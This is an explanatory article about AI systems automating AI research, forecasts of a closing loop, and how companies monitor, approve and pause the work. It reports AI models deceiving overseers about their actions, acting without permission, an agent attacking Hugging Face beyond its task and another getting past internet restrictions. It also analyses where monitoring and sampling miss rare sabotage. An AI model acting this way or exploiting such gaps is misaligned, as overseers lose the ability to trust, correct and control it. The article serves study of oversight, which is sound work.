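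They disagree more about the trend. Greenblatt saw no sign that the gap was growing rapidly, while Naam finds that it grows every month, because the tasks OpenAI's agents could handle lengthened much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied. The trend matters more than the size of the gap. A 33-fold difference is only about five doublings, which would take 20 months at one doubling every four months, but five years at one doubling a year.

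Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, argues that they are too unreliable for such ambitions. In September 2026 he disputed that GPT-6 Astra was general AI, Expansión reported. The low success rates at OpenAI and Google support his concern about reliability. Models in a loop can be less reliable when a program can check each result and discard the failures, but when nothing can check their work, errors carry over into the next model.

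Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, objects more fundamentally that language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, Alliancy reported in September. This year AI helped settle a mathematical problem that had been open for 87 years, according to 80,000 Hours, so language models can contribute to original work. But mathematical work can be checked unusually well, and success there is weak evidence of abilities that depend on the physical world. Even if LeCun is right about human-level intelligence, that might not delay the loop much, because AI research happens almost entirely on computers.

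Ord expects computing power to become a limit later. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of his series on AI and compute, he predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+". If half of progress comes from growth in computing power and that growth halves, progress slows by a quarter, even before counting the experiments that researchers can no longer run. Growth in the supply of chips has not slowed yet. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, a figure listed among the sources for 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*. Lifland and Kokotajlo also wrote in February that they expected growth in both training compute and human staff to slow, although they forecast early dates.

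Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. This does not directly contradict METR, which ruled out only faster growth in training compute. The economists' analysis does not establish how much of the acceleration is due to AI. If AI's share is much smaller than METR's 80%, the forecasts that rely on that figure are too early.

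### How earlier forecasts fared

The best-known forecast of a closing loop is *AI 2027*, a scenario published by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues in April 2025. In it, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates were somewhat later because they thought a long delay more plausible than a very early arrival.

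In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario with events and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the same sequence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. In July they raised the estimate to about 75%, which would move the sequence to between August 2027 and the end of 2028. Since METR's report, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI's contribution to the pace of research is five months ahead of the scenario. The scenario was therefore too fast on most of what could be measured, but may have been too slow on AI's contribution to research, which matters most for the loop. That second judgement depends on METR's 80% figure.

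Greenblatt's forecasts moved in both directions. After OpenAI released GPT-5, he concluded in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) that full automation of AI research within three years was about half as likely as he had thought. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, he gave Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027 about a 6% chance of coming true. According to Mowshowitz, he expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

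Progress was fastest on software tasks whose results were easy and cheap to check, and he underestimated it. He had expected agents to manage such tasks at about four times the length of METR's, but the actual factor was around 20, and possibly well over 100. Most of this progress didn't show up in ordinary work inside the companies, so judging by the easily checked tasks alone would have suggested far more automation than had happened.

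Todd was also sceptical in the spring of 2026. He calculated that AI was speeding up overall progress by about 1.2 times, too little to explain the jump at Claude Mythos, and thought a fluke or an unusually large training run was more likely. He may have been right at the time. METR thinks that other causes played a large role when the acceleration began in late 2025 and that AI's share grew later. Todd proposed checking, among other tests, whether the next one or two big releases were also above the trend. The scores of the models Anthropic has released since Mythos fit a faster trend, but they also fit a single jump followed by the old pace. Its newest models are better evidence of a faster trend, but they are unreleased and their scores come from the company's own index.

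Another forecast from early 2026, in *METR Time Horizons*, was that the rapid growth in the length of tasks models can complete would slow in 2026 or 2027. Companies had been putting a growing share of their computing into reinforcement learning, and that share cannot keep rising at the same rate once it is large. METR said in May that its tasks could no longer reliably measure models that manage more than 16 hours of work, so the benchmark behind the forecast cannot show whether this growth has slowed for the strongest models.

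Cautious forecasters have been wrong too. The Forecasting Research Institute says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert on its panel is substantially underestimating progress. That is a reason to doubt the panel's 2050 date, but not to replace it with 2027, because AI looks stronger on benchmarks than in ordinary research work.

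## What humans still decide

Even if a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, people could keep some decisions in the cycle for themselves. They now make some decisions because AI is worse at them, and others because they don't want to hand them over. A rough test is whether a company would give the decision to an AI that made it as well as its best employee. If so, the human role will disappear as models improve, perhaps without anyone noticing. Otherwise, the role will last as long as people are willing to accept slower progress or the loss of a lead.

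### From goals to release

Setting goals is mostly a matter of choice. Predicting which abilities customers will pay for doesn't settle what anyone should build, even if a model may soon do it better than any manager. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and co-founder Greg Brockman write that society has to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence.

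People also choose to keep control of the held-out tests, even though a model might write better ones than its developers. A successor's score would mean little if the system that built it could change the test.

In a sample week in July, Anthropic used 6% of its computing power for safety and 12% for research led by AI, according to KultureGeek's *Claude dirige déjà 26 % de la recherche d'Anthropic*. A model could become better than people at predicting which experiments will be worth the computing power they use, but the share for safety depends on how much risk the company is willing to accept.

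People also decide whether to approve a training run and whether to accept its result. In September, OpenAI's researchers found that GPT-6.1 Astra, a candidate successor to GPT-6 Astra, was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more inclined to act without permission. OpenAI cancelled the release, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The company hopes to train the same base model again. Software can run most of the tests that inform such a decision, but a person has to decide how much deception is acceptable.

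### Why research direction is still human

Choosing a research direction is the clearest example of a role people keep because they are better at it than AI. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors.

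Experience matters in choosing which ideas to test because large experiments are expensive. Suppose a team has 100 ideas, of which 10 would work at full scale, and can afford five large experiments. If it picks at random, it will find an average of 0.5 good ideas. If an experienced researcher's picks are good 40% of the time, it will find an average of two. Picking at random, the team would need 20 experiments to match that, or four times the computing. If each experiment cost only a few dollars, the team could test all 100 ideas and would hardly need her judgement.

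Expensive experiments also make this judgement hard to train into a model. A model can practise repairing bugs thousands of times a day, but each lesson about what works in a large run requires carrying one out.

The best evidence that AI lags comes from the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, in which agents did all the engineering for two research questions and reviewers rejected both papers. Their explanation, quoted in Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), is that the agents were used to improving a result step by step, which works when a score shows whether each step helped. That didn't help them choose hypotheses, decide what evidence would settle the question, or recognise that an approach had failed and start again. Salvaggio adds that many copies of one model share the same training, so they bring less variety than the same number of people would.

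METR's findings at Anthropic support the same conclusion, though less firmly. According to ETV Bharat, METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training by itself, but Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life".

Some evidence suggests that the gap is closing. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, and sometimes beat human experts. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks AI could help produce fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). But picking the better of two ideas is much easier than coming up with a new one,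 or seeing that neither is worth testing. AI will probably take over ranking proposed ideas well before it takes over deciding what to research.

### Approval without understanding

Suppose an agent proposes a change to the training code. According to its summary, the change raises accuracy and passes all the tests, and the agent's last 200 changes caused no trouble. The engineer who must approve it has ten minutes and wrote none of the surrounding code. She can reject the change but has no grounds to, and requiring her approval does little except delay it.

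This hardly counts as oversight under Chan, Padarath and colleagues' definition, which requires a person both to understand the research process and to exercise informed control over it. The "oversight gap" is the difference between how much oversight the process needs and how much it gets.

Automation can narrow the gap. Agents leave full logs of their work, and a company can monitor them continuously, which human staff wouldn't accept. Researchers who no longer write routine code also have more time for checking, if they don't spend it making models more capable. But people who stop doing the work gradually lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot errors in it, while agents produce more for them to check. A company might also employ fewer researchers, which would leave decisions about dangerous capabilities to a handful of people.

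*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes Anthropic's prospectus, in which the company warns investors that it "may lose visibility across certain processes" as its use of Claude grows. Anthropic also warned in October that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterward, and in November it said this had already happened. People who learn of a change late have less chance to decide anything about it.

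A company could measure how reliable its approvals are by planting known errors in agents' work and counting how many the reviewers catch. Chan, Padarath and colleagues recommend a related check, in which companies look back at how well their oversight worked, though they rate it the most laborious of the oversight measures they propose for companies.

### Thirty thousand agents

In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at the same time on Anthropic's main internal platform. Suppose each agent produces *w* pieces of work a day that deserve a review, and each review takes *t* hours. With *N* agents, and *R* reviewers who each spend *h* hours a day on nothing else, the share of the work that people can review is

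$$\frac{Rh}{Nwt}$$

The number of agents is Anthropic's, but the other figures here are only illustrative. With 1,000 reviewers working six hours a day, and four pieces of work per agent:

| Agents | 15 minutes per review | 5 minutes per review |
|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 20% | 60% |
| 300,000 | 2% | 6% |

The lower row is plausible. In February 2026, FAI's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicted that each leading company's effective workforce would grow to tens of thousands within a year or two, and then to hundreds of thousands.

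People can measure how careless agents are by reading a sample of their work instead of all of it, but a sample is unlikely to catch a rare, serious act. If 1% of the work is flawed, a random sample of 300 pieces will include a flawed one 95% of the time. If the only flaw is a single act of sabotage in 100,000 pieces, a sample of that size will include it 0.3% of the time.

AI can also do most of the reviewing. At Anthropic, an automatic check examines each action before an agent carries it out, and a second system looks for problems afterward. In August the first check screened more than a billion actions and blocked about one in 47,000, KultureGeek reports. The second flagged one or two exchanges in every thousand for further analysis. About 50 priority cases a week reached a person, or roughly one for every 4.5 million actions. These figures cover checks for misbehaviour, so they don't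 show how carefully people review the research itself. The low block rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the filter misses things.

At OpenAI, classifiers read the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). If an alert indicates a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alert is false, or they must pause the activity. A shortage of reviewers therefore stops the work instead of letting it continue. OpenAI estimates that the system adds 20% to the computing used by the work it monitors.

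The third reply is that people can leave small decisions to agents and approve only the big ones. A company trains few frontier models a year, so its leaders can take weeks over each decision. But agents increasingly produce the evidence for those decisions, so a faulty result can pass through thousands of unread steps and reach the leaders as one line in a summary. Sarma and colleagues add that research agents have insider access to code, data and models, so an attacker who compromised one could subtly influence future systems. Approving only major decisions therefore works best alongside sampling and monitoring, which give the approvers some reason to trust the summary.

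### What companies have promised

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be safety cases, evidence-based arguments that a risk is acceptable, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee.

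The guidelines are meant to make approval more than a formality. Someone outside the training team writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the argument and independently estimates the risk, and the team has to reply, according to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. A research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. If new evidence undermines the case, OpenAI should pause every run that relies on it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes similar safety reviews at two later stages, before a model moves from research to internal use and before release. The reviewers all work for the company that wants the model, but a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process.

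In its November filing, Anthropic had said only that it did not expect to manage safely without substantial human oversight. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more forceful on 30 November, calling it "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company to let a model build its successor with no human involvement, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period after training a model that advances the frontier. For that time, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable, though safety work is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. A waiting period sets a minimum time for each cycle of improvement, which Ord showed is enough to rule out infinite growth in finite time. If a new model arrives every six months, 14 days adds little to the time between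 models, at most about 8%, but if one arrived every month, it would add nearly half. The older model can also keep doing research during the wait, so the rule delays the new model's contribution more than it slows research overall.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) says he thinks the promise is far too small. He supposes that a runaway loop would need six more generations of Claude to reach a critical level, in which case six 14-day waiting periods would add up to a delay of 12 weeks. The version Amodei wants from Congress would add a serious delay of 12 to 18 months, but Häggström argues that companies have to stop altogether.

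Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed embedded evaluators, outsiders with the same kind of access as employees. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, they would check whether a company follows its stated practices, report incidents and help assess the training process as well as finished models. Anthropic has committed to this, and Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Evaluators can make it harder for a company to pretend that people are in control, but their tasks don't include stopping a training run. Mathur explains in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei's proposed law would give that power to regulators, who could block internal training as well as releases.

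Governments would first need to know how much of the research AI does. Sarma and colleagues point out that companies don't systematically report what share of their research they have automated, how much computing they give to experiments directed by AI, or how much of each model's improvement comes from AI's ideas. Their paper proposes policies meant to work whether progress is fast or slow. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that companies report some of this to governments in confidence, along with how often they use AI in high-stakes decisions and how often AI systems try to subvert control. The think tank IFP wants Congress to require companies to disclose how they manage the risks of automated research. It also wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at least $84 million a year so that officials can understand what companies disclose.

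### The pauses of 2026

Companies stopped parts of the cycle several times in 2026. The first case in the table comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The second happened after OpenAI's agents went beyond an assigned task in July and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The last case comes partly from Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work*.

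| Reported | Company | What stopped | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI | Internal access to a model for long tasks | Failures that earlier tests had not caught |
| August | OpenAI | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and its largest planned run | The Hugging Face attack, and signs that Astra might have critical cyber abilities |
| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | An agent got past internet restrictions |
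| September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Deception and acting without permission |
| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model, until January at the earliest, and some releases | Protecting the weights and improving alignment |

These pauses are good evidence that people can still stop the cycle, though they delayed only parts of it. OpenAI continued smaller training runs in August, and Anthropic's smaller research projects are continuing. Most of OpenAI's pauses came after something had gone wrong, whereas Amodei says no incident prompted Anthropic's. In every case the company decided when to stop, and people were still running the research. If agents mostly ran the loop, pausing it would mean halting work that few employees fully understood.

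Companies may not stop, mainly because their competitors might continue. OpenAI says the September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei calls six weeks a very substantial delay, because the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart and usually lead Chinese developers by a year at most. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November.

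Anthropic had already changed its rules for this reason. Until February 2026, it had pledged to stop training if a model crossed a danger threshold and the company could not be sure the model was safe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In the policy that replaced this pledge, Anthropic warns that if one developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* calls this a collective action problem. But a company that uses this argument to keep going gives its rivals a reason to do the same. thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* makes this objection, arguing that Anthropic's race to superintelligence induces others to race too.

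That is why most calls for a slower pace ask for common rules. Employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking governments to pace frontier development. Fist, Khan and colleagues review the letter's claims in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* and accept, with some reservations, that rapid progress toward fully automated AI research has empirical support. Pachocki proposed in November that developers agree not to cross certain capability limits until they can better understand and monitor AI. His proposal doesn't specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to set up a joint safety standards body by early 2027.

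Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects to giving regulators this power. He says that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never discusses aligning the officials who could switch it off, and that such rules would let established companies shut out newcomers.

### Whether people should keep these decisions

Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, summarises the thinking of Amodei and others: if AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to let it decide is irrational, perhaps even unethical. Her sources describe a consensus among some Anthropic employees that humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. They compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive far less once statistics show the cars are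 safer. In 2024 Amodei imagined AI systems leading research projects and giving orders to the people on them.

Nobody in this account proposes letting today's models train their successors alone. Amodei has also said that people will want to stay in charge in many cases, even if they make worse decisions than AI would. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

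Opponents of a handover don't accept that better results would justify it. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people "should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman and Brockman argue that even a perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control if it were far beyond human understanding. They say OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender control to it. OpenAI still aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, so it is willing to give up much of the work but not its authority.

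The comparison with cars is weakest for the most important decisions. Cars make millions of trips, and crashes are easy to count. To show with 95% confidence that an AI system makes a disastrous choice less than 1% of the time, the system would have to make about 300 choices in a row without one. That would take 75 years at a company that accepts four successors a year, and some bad choices might not show for a long time. But agents run thousands of small experiments and can repeat the ones that fail. A company could therefore build a convincing record on small experiments and hand those choices to AI long before it had comparable evidence about approving a successor.
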